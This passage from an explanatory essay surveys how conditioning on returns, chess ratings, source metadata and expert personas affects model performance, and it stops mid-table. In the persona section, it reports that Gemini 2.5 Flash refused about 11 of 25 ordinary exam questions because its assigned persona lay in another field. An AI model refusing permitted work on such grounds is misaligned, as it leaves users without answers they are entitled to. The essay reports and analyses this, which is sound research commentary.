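Suppose a game lasts *H* steps with at most one point per step, the chance of a random deviation at each step is at most ε, and the requested return has probability at least α. Then the average shortfall is at most ε(1/α + 2)*H*². The ratio ε/α matters most, because even a small chance of random deviation can cause a large shortfall when the requested return is rare.

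One of their examples, with numbers added, shows how. A good move succeeds 99% of the time, but players choose it only 1% of the time. The usual move, which they choose otherwise, succeeds 1% of the time. The good move then accounts for 0.01 × 0.99 of all plays as successes and the usual move for 0.99 × 0.01, so a model conditioned on success picks the good move only half the time. If the usual move succeeded only once in 10,000 tries, and the good move failed as rarely, the model would pick the good move 99% of the time. This fits a later result in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl and Szehr, 2025) that such methods are near-optimal when the environment is close enough to deterministic. The rarer good play is in the data, the closer to deterministic the environment must be.

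Conditioning on a good outcome can require a lot of data even when luck plays no part. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a deterministic game of *H* steps in which the better opening can lead to high scores, but the recorded players usually waste it. Any score below *H*/2 is then evidence for the worse opening, and learning to favour the better one takes around 10^(*H*/2) recorded games, or ten billion for a game of 20 steps. The cause resembles predictor-policy incoherence, since the model's estimate of an opening depends on what weaker players did after it.

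They found the same weakness in an experiment where a point moves around a plane towards a goal. Return conditioning did well when the score rose gradually near the goal. It failed when a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, because the random walks that reached it had usually lost more points in the ring than they gained. The walks followed the same rule in both cases. On most of the standard benchmarks they tried, methods that estimate average returns did better than return conditioning, but return conditioning did better on a small set of good human demonstrations.

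### Asking for more than anyone has scored

If no recorded game reached the requested score, P(return | state) in the formula is zero and the conditional probability is undefined. The model's behaviour then depends on how its network extrapolates.

A request that was reasonable at the start of a game can become almost impossible to meet later on. *Bayesian Reparameterization of Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Energy-based Models* (2023) gives the example of asking for 20 more points from a Pong player who has lost 19, in a game that ends when one side has 20.

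Chen and colleagues found that on the Atari game Seaquest, asking the model for more than the best recorded score could raise its score further. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found this less reliable in models trained to control a simulated walking robot. A simple network's return rose with the target until the target reached roughly the best return in its data. With higher targets, its performance dropped sharply if most of the data was poor, but not if the data was better.

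The Decision Transformer's performance stayed steady on all the datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues suspected that this was because the model ignored targets it hadn't seen. They merged the target and the state into a single input so that the network could no longer ignore either one. Performance then followed the target closely, and fell quickly once the target went beyond the range of the data. A model that performs well when given a very high target may therefore be ignoring that target.

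Yang and Zhang (2026) report in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* that several return-conditioned models hardly respond to the target when they control HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Chen and colleagues had found that results on the same robot matched the target almost perfectly. Their records came from a controller that was still learning, so they probably covered a wide range of scores, which may explain the difference.

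Some evidence does favour high targets. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests on nine sets of robot data, in which the targets that gave the best performance were usually above the highest return in the data. This shows that the targets helped, but not that the models reached them.

### Recent repairs

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) gave the method a better defence than its inventors had. It showed that if a game ends in success or failure, a model that conditions exactly on success never succeeds less often than the players it learned from. In the gambling example, conditioning raises the chance of a return of exactly 1 from 1/2 to 5/6. The average return is still negative only because the condition "a return of 1" doesn't account for how much the gamble can lose.

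Russo also shows that conditioning achieves almost nothing when the choice of action barely affects the chance of success, because success is then weak evidence about which action is better. Suppose one slot machine pays out 49.5% of the time and another 50.5%, and the recorded player uses them equally. The better machine accounts for 50.5% of the wins, so a model that imitates the winning plays wins 50.005% of the time instead of 50%. In a game with a single move, the relative improvement equals the variance of the actions' success rates divided by the square of their average.

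The guarantee can fail if success means passing a high threshold. In Russo's example, 100 machines pay between 0 and 1. One reliably pays about 0.9. The others average 0.5, but tend to pay either very little or nearly the maximum. If the recorded player picks at random, the reliable machine accounts for 1% of all plays and about 3% of payouts above 0.8. But it accounts for only about 0.2% of payouts above 0.99, because the erratic machines reach that level more often. The same problem appeared in the skill-plus-luck calculation for authors.

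Other recent work tries to make the model's results depend more reliably on the target. Yang and Zhang train a second network to estimate the average return after each action, and penalise the model if a higher target leads it to a worse action by that estimate. In *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making*, Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate several actions from slightly different targets and choose the one whose estimated return is closest to the one requested. This brought results closer to the targets even when they had removed much of the high-scoring data.

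*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) addresses the method's inability to combine the opening of one game with the ending of another. Given three recorded games with scores of 75, 80 and 81, an ordinary return-conditioned model can do no better than 81, even if a combination would score more. Liu, Yang and colleagues instead condition the model at each step on the best return that any recorded game achieved from the current position. This makes sense in a deterministic game, but in a game of chance the best recorded return may have come from a lucky gamble, which the model would then repeat.

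*π∗0.6* (2025) applies the idea to robots by conditioning the model on a yes-or-no label for whether an action was better than expected. As *ExToken* (2026) explains, a value function trained on the recorded attempts supplies these labels, so the model can train on bad attempts as well as good ones. With accurate estimates, only the safe action in the gambling example would be labelled better than expected, since both gambles are worse than the player's average of −2.17. *π∗0.6* warns that strengthening the condition too much while the robot is operating can make its behaviour aggressive.

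All of these repairs except Liu and colleagues' basic method add an estimate of what an action achieves on average. When luck is involved, a single recorded outcome is a poor substitute for that estimate.

### Praise, prizes and acceptance

Someone who prompts a language model with "this paper won the best paper award" is also conditioning on an outcome. Weak papers can win because referees disagree, committees have favourites, and some results turn out well by chance. If 10% of submissions to a conference are strong, and referees accept 60% of the strong papers and 20% of the weak ones (all invented numbers), only a quarter of the accepted papers are strong. A model that conditions on acceptance alone should therefore write a weak paper three times out of four.

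ESPER suggests describing a track record instead. If each author's papers are either all strong or all weak, and the referees judge each paper independently, five acceptances out of five would raise the probability that the author is strong from 10% to 96%. A long run of ordinary successes is less likely to be luck than the single award, even though the award sounds more impressive. Like any claim in a prompt, the track record would help only if the model treated it as true.

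Text differs from games because, when a model writes without interruption, each token it chooses is simply added to the text. Russo points out that this process is deterministic, so imitating the choices that led to success also reproduces the successful texts. A valid proof stays valid every time someone writes it out, unlike a winning gamble, which may lose next time. If a proof checker decides what counts as success, a model that could condition exactly on passing would write only valid proofs. Human referees' verdicts involve luck, but only after the text is finished. By Russo's result, this luck can weaken the preference for texts that referees tend to accept but can't reverse it. Whether those texts are also good depends on the referees.

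Chance affects the outcome again when other people or systems contribute to the text. A model that negotiates with a customer or trades shares depends on responses it doesn't control, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks where return conditioning may fail. For example, a transcript of a successful sale may show a reckless offer that an unusually generous buyer happened to accept.

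Missing information can have the same effect as chance, as it did for the model that imitated experts who knew a padlock's code. Conditioning on success helps a model choose between approaches it can evaluate, but it doesn't supply the missing information.

The other main difference makes conditioning on a good outcome harder with text. Every game in these experiments had a return on the same scale, so the model could learn what a higher number meant. Most documents have no score, and any praise may come from the work's own author.

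## Experiments that label the author's skill or source

Recorded chess games come with a reliable label of each player's skill, which most documents lack for their authors. Chess websites calculate players' ratings from their results, so nobody can get a high rating just by claiming to be strong. A model trained on games with the ratings attached can condition on a player's skill, whereas a return-conditioned model conditions on the result of one game.

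### Playing at a stated rating

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a chess model called Allie in this way. Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters that treats a game as a text, with moves in place of words. It learned from 91 million fast games on the website Lichess, and the text of each game began with both players' ratings.

Ratings run from about 500 for beginners to about 3000 for the best professionals. Since few games involve any one exact rating, Allie has no separate token for each. It learned one vector for a rating of 500 and another for 3000, and represents any other rating *k* as a mixture:

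*e*ₖ = γ × *e*_weak + (1 − γ) × *e*_strong, where γ = (3000 − *k*)/2500

A rating of 2500 is one-fifth weak and four-fifths strong.

Allie then played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. One version set both players' ratings to the opponent's and sampled a move from the predicted probabilities. Another always played the most probable move for a player rated 2500. Two more used search, guided by Allie's predictions of the next moves and the winner, to explore what might follow each candidate move. The fixed search explored 50 continuations per move. The adaptive search explored 50 on average, but more in positions where Allie predicted a person would think for longer.

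Some of the games tested Maia, an earlier family of nine models that each learned from players in a narrow band of ratings. The highest band starts at 1900. Each opponent played the Maia model with the closest rating.

The table gives each system's performance rating, which is the rating its results suggest. For example, a player who scores 75% against a group of opponents has a performance rating 193 points above the group's rating.

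| System | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling at the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, most probable move at 2500 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, Allie roughly matched opponents rated below 2100. It scored only 11.1% against opponents rated above 2400, although its input labelled it with the same rating as theirs.

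### Imitating an expert without the expert's calculations

Allie played 364 points below the 2500 level its rating label specified, mainly because it didn't predict the moves of 2500-rated players accurately enough. The label puts nearly all the probability on players of the right strength, so uncertainty about the player's skill can't be the main cause. A perfect predictor that sampled from its own probabilities would play as well as 2500-rated players do, without any search.

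Suppose that four moves look natural, but only one works, and a strong player can find it by calculating ahead. A model that can't do the calculation should give each move a probability of 25%, even if it assigns a probability of 100% to the player finding the right one. This is the same as the earlier game with the prize and the frog, except that the result of a calculation replaces the hidden prize.

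The model could then make the same mistake as in that game and, after sampling one of the four moves, take the high rating as evidence that the move was sound. One opponent, rated 2038, complained that Allie had given up a piece in a bad sacrifice. This mistake could produce such a sacrifice, although people also make bad sacrifices.

The results with search suggest that Allie was limited more by computation than by knowledge. Search raised its performance by 392 points, from 2136 to 2528, without adding any games to the training data. If the games were spread evenly across the systems and rating bands, each figure would come from fewer than 200 games, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

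Search also favours moves that are likely to win, so it could have made Allie stronger without making it a better imitation of strong players. But adaptive search improved Allie's predictions of moves by players rated 2300 and above, which is better evidence that it supplied some of the calculation those players do. Across all ratings, the share of moves Allie predicted correctly rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

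A shortage of strong games might also explain the weakness. Only about one Lichess player in 250 is rated 2500 or above. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues partly corrected for this by selecting roughly equal numbers of games from each 100-point rating band. Halving the data made Allie's predictions 1.0 percentage point less accurate, while doubling the model's size made them only 0.3 points more accurate. Those figures are averages over all ratings, so they don't rule out a shortage of games at the highest ratings.

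Better training data can also reduce the need for search. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues mention an earlier network that reached grandmaster strength without search after learning from a chess engine's evaluations of positions. So Allie's limit comes from what a network of its kind learned from human games, and doesn't apply to every network that plays without search.

Small chances of error also add up over a game. If a model has an extra 1% chance per move of a losing blunder, about a third of its 40-move games will contain one. Always playing the most probable move avoids most of the rare slips, and it raised Allie's performance by 124 points, so random slips might explain about a third of the shortfall.

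Opponents often complained that Allie blundered late in the game, yet its predictions of human moves became more accurate as games went on. Both can be true because the predictions were tested on games between people, so their accuracy doesn't measure how well Allie copes with positions produced by its own mistakes. Search may also have prevented some of these blunders, so the experiment doesn't show exactly how much of the gain came from supplying the expert's calculation.

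### What a low rating hides

Lowering the rating given to a chess model can make it play badly in positions where it has the information to play well. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Playing Dumb* with Maia-2, a single model that takes the players' ratings as an input. They collected over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating but finds the best move when given a high one.

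They first tested whether a low rating removes chess knowledge from the model's internal state. For each of 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, they trained a linear classifier to predict from that state whether the concept applied. The classifiers averaged about 96% accuracy, which hardly changed with the rating.

They then retrained only Maia-2's last layer, which turns the internal state into probabilities for moves. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Since the last layer is linear, it can't do much calculation, so most of what the model needed to find the best move must already have been in the internal state. Amplifying some of the model's internal features also recovered part of the lost accuracy.

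This doesn't show that Maia-2 has the ability of a strong player, because Jiao and colleagues chose positions that it could already solve when given a high rating. They also trained a separate last layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage when applied to other concepts. Still, the result shows that a model can play like a weak player while retaining what it would need to play better. Giving the model a high rating can elicit this hidden ability, but not calculations that the network doesn't do at any rating.

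In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) examined how the rating affects the internal calculation of the chess model Maia-3. The model has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which pass information between squares of the board. Litman switched off each head in turn, at ratings from 700 to 2500, and measured how much the model's score for a move changed.

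As the rating rose, the heads that mattered lay deeper in the network. Their average depth increased by 0.5 to 0.9 layers for forks that attack the king and queen at once, depending on the piece. It also increased by 0.2 to 0.3 layers for outright blunders, even though the model became less likely to play them. So the shift doesn't simply reflect greater confidence in the move. The rating seems to change how the network uses its eight layers, but it can't add computation as search does.

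Maia-3 also accepts ratings that no human has. *Chessformer* (2026), which introduced the model, mixes two vectors as Allie does, but places the weak one at 0 and the strong one at 5000. A user could enter 4000, although the strongest people are rated about 3000. The result would depend on how the network extrapolates, as with a target return above any recorded score.

### A true label that has no effect

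A reliable label can also have no effect on a model's behaviour. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *ChessGPT*, further trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on chess games, books, articles and forum posts. They kept the players' ratings, which often appear in a text header at the start of a game record. The games came from ordinary Lichess users, professionals and chess engines, with ratings up to 3700.

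They then asked the model for moves at different ratings and scored each move by how often it had led to a win in the data. Random moves would score about 50.

| Stated rating | Move score |
|---|---|
| 700–1000 | 59.4 |
| 1200–1500 | 58.9 |
| 1700–2000 | 59.6 |
| 2700–3000 | 59.8 |

Each score has a margin of error of about one point, so the rating had no measurable effect. Feng and colleagues suggest that the model learned an average way of playing and used it at every rating, perhaps because its training didn't emphasise ratings enough. Players of different strengths often choose the same move, and the earlier moves give some indication of their skill, so ignoring the header may have increased the model's log loss only slightly. The score could also be too crude to detect a modest improvement.

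Allie had the advantage of special inputs for the ratings and balanced data. A skill description in an ordinary text header is closer to what people write in prompts. If a model can ignore a true rating in a header, a bad answer to an expert prompt doesn't prove that the model inferred the wrong expert, because the description may not have changed its estimate of the author.

### Playing better than the players in the data

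A chess model can outplay everyone whose games it was trained on, even without skill labels. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on Lichess games without giving them the players' ratings. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the most probable token, the first two played at about 1500. The third did not exceed the highest rating in its training data.

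Their explanation is that the most probable move acts as a majority vote. Suppose three equally common players each find the best move 40% of the time and otherwise make a favourite mistake, different for each player. A model that has learned their average gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 20%. If it samples at these probabilities, it plays no better than they do, but if it always picks the most probable move, it always plays the best one. If all three players favoured the same mistake, that mistake would have a probability of 60%, and a model that picks the most probable move would always make it.

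Zhang, Zhu and colleagues assume that every player is equally likely to be the author. They prove that an ideal predictor can't do better than the best player at temperature one, and that at a sufficiently low temperature it beats the best player if and only if always choosing the most probable move does.

Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of best moves from 22.6% to 29.6% for the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000. The average chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points, but the gain was much larger in a small number of positions. The researchers attribute the third model's failure to less varied play among its stronger players. Moves did vary less in that model's training data, but three datasets are too few to establish the cause, and the researchers could compare only positions that occurred often.

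This effect may explain why Maia, whose strongest model learned from players rated about 1900, performed at 2138. It also makes Allie's result at 2500 look worse. If Allie had learned exactly how 2500-rated players move, choosing their most common move should probably have made it at least as strong as them. It performed at only 2260, so its most probable moves must often have been worse than theirs.

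Low temperature helps when most authors would be right and their errors differ. It doesn't help in the earlier breakthrough example, because most authors who write such a header are cranks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues say that removing errors this way isn't evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

### Web addresses in pretraining

Allie's use of ratings follows an older method for text. Developers put a label before each training document, and users start their prompts with the label they want. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues trained a language model called CTRL with "control codes" that gave the source of each text.

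In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) placed the name of the source website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document for the first 90% of training. The model had to predict the document but not the address. They left out the addresses for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten sets of questions. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The addresses therefore cut the data needed by a third, but improved the score at equal data by only one percentage point. Each result comes from a single training run.

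They then tested whether starting the prompt with a good web address would improve the answers. The next table shows the results when the model saw no worked examples. 4chan is a forum with a reputation for offensive posts, and Fact Monster is a trivia site.

| Address in the prompt | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
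| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The source made a difference of up to 7.3 percentage points on CommonsenseQA, so the model must have been able to answer some of the questions it got wrong when the prompt pointed to 4chan. But a trivia site's address also shows that the text is a quiz, so part of the gain may come from making the task clear, as with the translation prompts for GPT-3.

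When Gao and colleagues gave the model five worked examples, adding an address made up to suit each set of questions raised the average only from 56.7% to 57.2%. The ordinary model, which had never trained with addresses, gained 0.1 points from the same addresses. Worked examples already make the task clear, which may be why the address added so little.

Faster training doesn't depend on the model learning from sites' names which ones are trustworthy. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, the average was again 56.7%. Knowing which documents came from the same site, which the string still showed, seems to have been enough. The model could have learned from the documents themselves which groups were worth more attention, or just how the groups differ.

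### When labels fail to help

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found a similar benefit from full web addresses but did not reproduce the result of Gao and colleagues' own method, possibly because they used different training data and a different evaluation program. Their models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens, with labels on 90% of the text. With five worked examples in the prompt, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8% on nine sets of questions, against 46.7% for ordinary training. Without examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.

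Labels for quality or for topic and format didn't help training, and adding them to the addresses removed the benefit. They did help a little at test time. With a label chosen to suit the questions, the average rose by:

- 0.5 points for the model trained with addresses;
- 0.8 points for the one trained with topics and formats;
- 0.4 points for the one trained with quality scores.

In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) offer a possible reason why addresses helped only with longer prompts. They generated strings of symbols from 32 artificial grammars and trained models on them. Labels in half of the training strings showed all, some or none of the five choices that defined the grammar. The researchers tested the models without labels, so each model had to infer the label from the prompt, as it would infer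 a latent author. A labelled example teaches the model how text with that label continues, but gives it no practice at inferring the label.

After a prompt of five symbols, the model trained without labels completed 81% of strings grammatically, and the model trained with all five labels completed none. After 25 symbols, the figures were 82% and 83%. Tests on the models' internal states showed the same pattern. The fully labelled model couldn't identify the grammar from a short prompt but could from a longer one. A model trained with three of the five labels completed about 88% of strings grammatically after 10 or 25 symbols, more than either of the other two.

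All the models had nearly the same average log loss at every position, which is hard to reconcile with such a complete failure after short prompts. Small differences in probability may have decided which symbols they generated, so the effect may be much smaller in language. The trade-off is still plausible, because a model that is always told who is writing gets less practice at working that out from a short prompt.

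With longer texts, labels can improve a model's representation of the author. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to identify which of 13 writers had written a Guardian article, using a model's internal state after it had read up to 100 tokens. The classifiers did better on models trained with web addresses or detailed topic labels than on an ordinary model. A hundred tokens may be enough to avoid the problem that Higuchi and colleagues found with short prompts.

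### Labels for quality and reliability

A quality label seems closer than a web address to what the user wants. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues scored training text with a model of human preferences and put the score before the text, so users could then ask for high-scoring text. According to Higuchi and colleagues, the method made the model's output less toxic even without a score in the prompt.

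The scores in the later experiments measure something narrower. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues used web pages that a classifier had rated for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. The dataset contained only pages that scored at least 3, so a whole-number label could take only three values. Adding this label didn't speed up training. Adding the score to one decimal place did, and the model matched the ordinary model's final performance with 40% less data. Both scores come from the same classifier, so the whole-number label may have failed because it distinguished too few kinds of document.

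Even a fine-grained score has limited value for someone who wants correct answers, because a page can look educational and be wrong. Asking for a high score is therefore an observation conditional. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also tried strengthening the effect of the label "Quality Score: 5" and had GPT-4o grade the text out of 10. On health topics, the model trained with quality scores got 8.7, while an ordinary model given the same label, which it had never seen in training, got 8.1. On history, the ordinary model got 7.0 and the model trained with scores got 6.5. Training with true scores therefore gave no consistent advantage.

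Fan, Hashemi and colleagues found that labels may help even if they contain no information about the document. They put the same five new tokens before the training texts, and the model's average score rose from 46.7% to 47.1%. This gain is small, but the gains from real labels are also small. The model's attention to these tokens varied with the quality of the text, so it may have used them to track its own estimate of quality.

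Other work marks sources as reliable or unreliable. Gao and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li, who mixed invented biographies with unrelated text. Putting a special token before the biographies helped the model remember the facts in them. Higuchi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Krasheninnikov and colleagues in which tags for a source's reliability helped a model prioritize better information during fine-tuning. In both cases the label affected what the model learned from a document. For someone writing a prompt, it matters more whether the label can improve a trained model's answers.

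Developers already use source labels in large models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on texts that each began with labels for content type, language, domain and source. For about the first 3.8 trillion tokens, it was trained to predict both the labels and the text, and after that only the text. The stated purpose is to make training more efficient.

### Conditioning on genuine metadata

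Hubinger and colleagues proposed training with web addresses for a different reason. They wanted a condition that is harder to fake than a claim in the text. This works best if the label goes somewhere that authors can't write. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi put each address between two special tokens that don't occur in ordinary text, so only the developer can add such a label to the training data.

Such a label could greatly change the result in the earlier example, in which only 0.8% of documents with a header promising a breakthrough were real. Suppose that the real breakthrough appears on a certain journal's website, along with one in every 1,000 crank papers and no stories. Documents with both the header and the journal's address would then include, on average, 0.5 real breakthroughs for every 0.05 crank papers, so the chance of a real one would be 91%. The address in the user's prompt would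 be false, but the model would not discount it, because its training data would contain no false addresses.

The experiments support part of this proposal. Models trained with addresses respond to them more than ordinary models do. But some of the addresses that worked were made up, such as factquizmaster.com, which Gao and colleagues used. The model must have responded partly to its name, and someone could give a bad website a similar name. An address is strong evidence only if the model was trained on enough documents from the site to learn how good they are.

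Labels for the source can also bring in the confounding by topic described earlier. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi show this with a label for personal blogs about fashion and beauty, whose influence they increased with a factor γ:

adjusted score = score without label + γ × (score with label − score without label)

The scores are the numbers that the model converts into probabilities for the next token, and γ = 1 gives ordinary conditioning. When prompted to explain why Julius Caesar was assassinated, the model gave "his taste in makeup" as the reason at γ = 2 and "he wore too much jewelry" at γ = 4. The label was meant to set the kind of source, but it also changed what the model presented as fact. A label for a mathematics journal could similarly favour impressive terminology and fashionable topics as well as valid proofs.

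An address also shows where a text appeared but doesn't identify who wrote it. If AI systems write some of a journal's papers, the address doesn't rule out an AI author, so the risk that Hubinger and colleagues describe remains. A developer could add a label for human authorship, but someone would first have to find out which papers people had written.

Like Allie, a model given a perfect label may still lack the ability to do what the label calls for. When Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi gave their model the address of a medical news site and the words "Paris is known for", it listed the discovery of insulin among the city's achievements, though insulin was discovered in Toronto. The model had matched the site's subject and tone, but it had only 1.5 billion parameters and evidently couldn't reproduce a medical journalist's knowledge. A larger model would probably get this right, but it could still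 fail to produce a proof that nobody has found yet.

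## Experiments with expert and novice prompts

Most users cannot set a rating or source label that the model learned in training, so they write a persona prompt instead, which assigns the model an identity, such as "You are a world-class expert in physics". Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested such prompts in their guides. Nearly all tests of this advice use instruction-tuned models, for which the prompt is both a request and evidence about an author.

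### Expert personas on exam questions

Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Playing Pretend*. They tested six models from OpenAI and Google on 198 PhD-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry from GPQA Diamond, and on 300 ten-option questions in engineering, law and chemistry from MMLU-Pro. Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt.

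On GPQA Diamond, no expert persona reliably beat the plain prompt in any model. On MMLU-Pro, none helped in five of the six models, and the researchers found nine statistically significant losses. In the sixth, Gemini 2.0 Flash, five expert personas brought modest gains. The engineering expert scored 8.9 percentage points above the plain prompt, with a margin of error of about six points. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain.

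Matching the expert persona to the subject didn't help either. With a physics expert persona, the model did no better on physics questions than it did without a persona. A mismatched persona could do harm, and when Gemini 2.5 Flash had the persona of an expert in an unrelated field, it refused to answer about 11 times in 25, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. People normally guess on a multiple-choice exam when they don't know the answer, so the model seems to have treated the persona as a rule about which questions it may answer.

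For their plain prompt, Basil and colleagues used the standard system prompt for GPQA, which already describes the model as "a very intelligent assistant". Their margins of error were also about six points, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), at the University of Southern California, found that expert personas lowered accuracy on MMLU, an older test of knowledge. Accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a short one and 66.3% with a long one. On MT-Bench, in which another model marks open answers out of ten, long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65), science and engineering (0.60), reasoning (0.40), writing and role-play, but lowered them for coding (0.65), humanities (0.20) and mathematics (0.10).

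Hu and colleagues argue that a persona helps with what a model learned in instruction tuning, such as format and tone, but interferes with the recall of facts from pretraining. The MMLU result fits this explanation, particularly since they report larger losses in models more heavily trained to follow system prompts. The MT-Bench results fit less well, because Hu and colleagues class reasoning as an ability from pretraining when they explain the loss in mathematics, but reasoning was one of the categories that improved. Each category has only ten questions, so a single bad answer can produce a loss of 0.10. In one of their examples, a persona lowered the score for a question about dice from 9 to 1.5.

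The broadest of these tests had more favourable results for expert personas. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested nine open-weight models on 27 tasks, with over 21,000 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics. Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks. Llama-3.1-70B did best, improving on 37% of the tasks with one type of expert and getting worse on none. Very narrow experts hurt Gemma-2-27B on 22% of the tasks and helped it on 11%.

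The gains came mostly from personas tailored to each question. A second model read the question and named a fitting speciality, such as Minoan civilization or the properties of the ceiling function. On average, these narrow expert personas brought a significant gain, while a plain "expert in math" did not. But naming a narrow speciality also hints at how to approach the question, and that hint might have worked just as well without the word "expert".

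Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried personas that gave only a name or a favourite colour. The worst of these significantly changed the results in 14% to 59% of the tasks, nearly always for the worse, and accuracy fell by almost 30 points in the most extreme case. Picking the worst of twelve names or six colours exaggerates the problem, but irrelevant personas also reduced accuracy on average. Names and favourite colours aren't evidence of incompetence. Since almost any extra sentence about who the model is can be followed by a similar drop in accuracy, a drop after an expert prompt doesn't show that the model inferred a bad expert.

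### Why earlier results looked better

In an influential paper, *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases*, Salewski and colleagues (2023) found that models answered questions better when they impersonated an expert in the subject than when they impersonated an expert in something else. When the models impersonated people of different ages in a game with two slot machines, how much they explored changed with the impersonated age, much as it does in human development.

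Luz de Araujo and colleagues point out that the comparison between experts had no control without a persona. Suppose a model gets 70% of physics questions right by default, 70% as a physicist and 65% as a historian (invented numbers). The physicist beats the historian by five points but only matches the default, so the user gains nothing by asking for a physicist. Later results suggest that this is roughly what happens. Basil and colleagues found that some mismatched experts reduced performance and matched ones did not improve it. In the experiments of Luz de Araujo and colleagues, each step closer to the right field added only 0.2 points.

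A description of the person asking can have a similar effect. *Who's Asking?* (2025) gave the user a persona but did not describe the answerer. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, some models lost as much as 55% of their usual accuracy when the user's persona had nothing to do with the question. A user with a relevant background improved the accuracy of almost every model. The relevant personas may have led the models to infer a more specialised conversation, or the irrelevant details may have distracted them. In either case, an experiment that compares a relevant expert with an irrelevant one will show a difference even if claims of skill have no effect.

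The age of the models probably matters too. Luz de Araujo and colleagues reviewed 21 papers that used personas to improve performance, and 15 of them tested only OpenAI models, often without specifying which. An early model that misunderstood the task could gain from any prompt that clarified the task, as GPT-3 did with the "masterful" translator, but later assistants rarely need that help.

### A different kind of answer

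An expert persona changes answers to open questions a good deal but doesn't clearly improve them. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini 1,140 questions from medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers out of five without being shown which prompt had produced them.

| Prompt | Depth | Clarity | Accuracy | Overall |
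|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.05 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.05 | 4.37 |
| Best match from 38 expert roles | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.38 |

The expert answers were deeper and harder to read. The best-matched role scored slightly higher than no persona on requests for advice (4.40 against 4.38) and clearly lower on requests for an explanation (4.32 against 4.44). Someone with chest pain may want a cardiologist's caution, but someone who asks how interest rates affect inflation mostly wants a plain answer. Answers with a matched role were also longer, and the judge may have mistaken length and terminology for depth.

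Real requests show the same trade-off. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares requests from conversations in which users had assigned a role with versions rewritten to remove it. The eight models tested included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The role raised the score for expert depth by between 8 and 20 points out of 100 in six of them and hardly changed it in the other two. In one case, adding "as a data scientist" to a request about predicting sepsis turned a generic answer into one that warned against giving too much fluid to patients with brain injuries.

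All eight models got worse at following explicit requirements, such as writing exactly eight sentences or using no commas. The share of answers that met every requirement fell by 17 to 30 points, and longer answers didn't account for the drop. The models also invented more supporting detail, most often statistics and the names of institutions, though mainly because they wrote more. It is unclear whether the role made the answers more correct, since the direction of the effect depended on which model judged them.

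Inferring a more skilled author shouldn't make a model worse at counting sentences, but receiving one more instruction might, because the role would compete with the other requirements for priority.

### Asking for less skill

Prompts lower performance more easily than they raise it. Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?* They asked seven models to solve 100 school-level word problems while playing a middle-school student who was either strong or weak at mathematics, and averaged the results over three runs.

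| Model | No persona | Strong student | Weak student |
|---|---|---|---|
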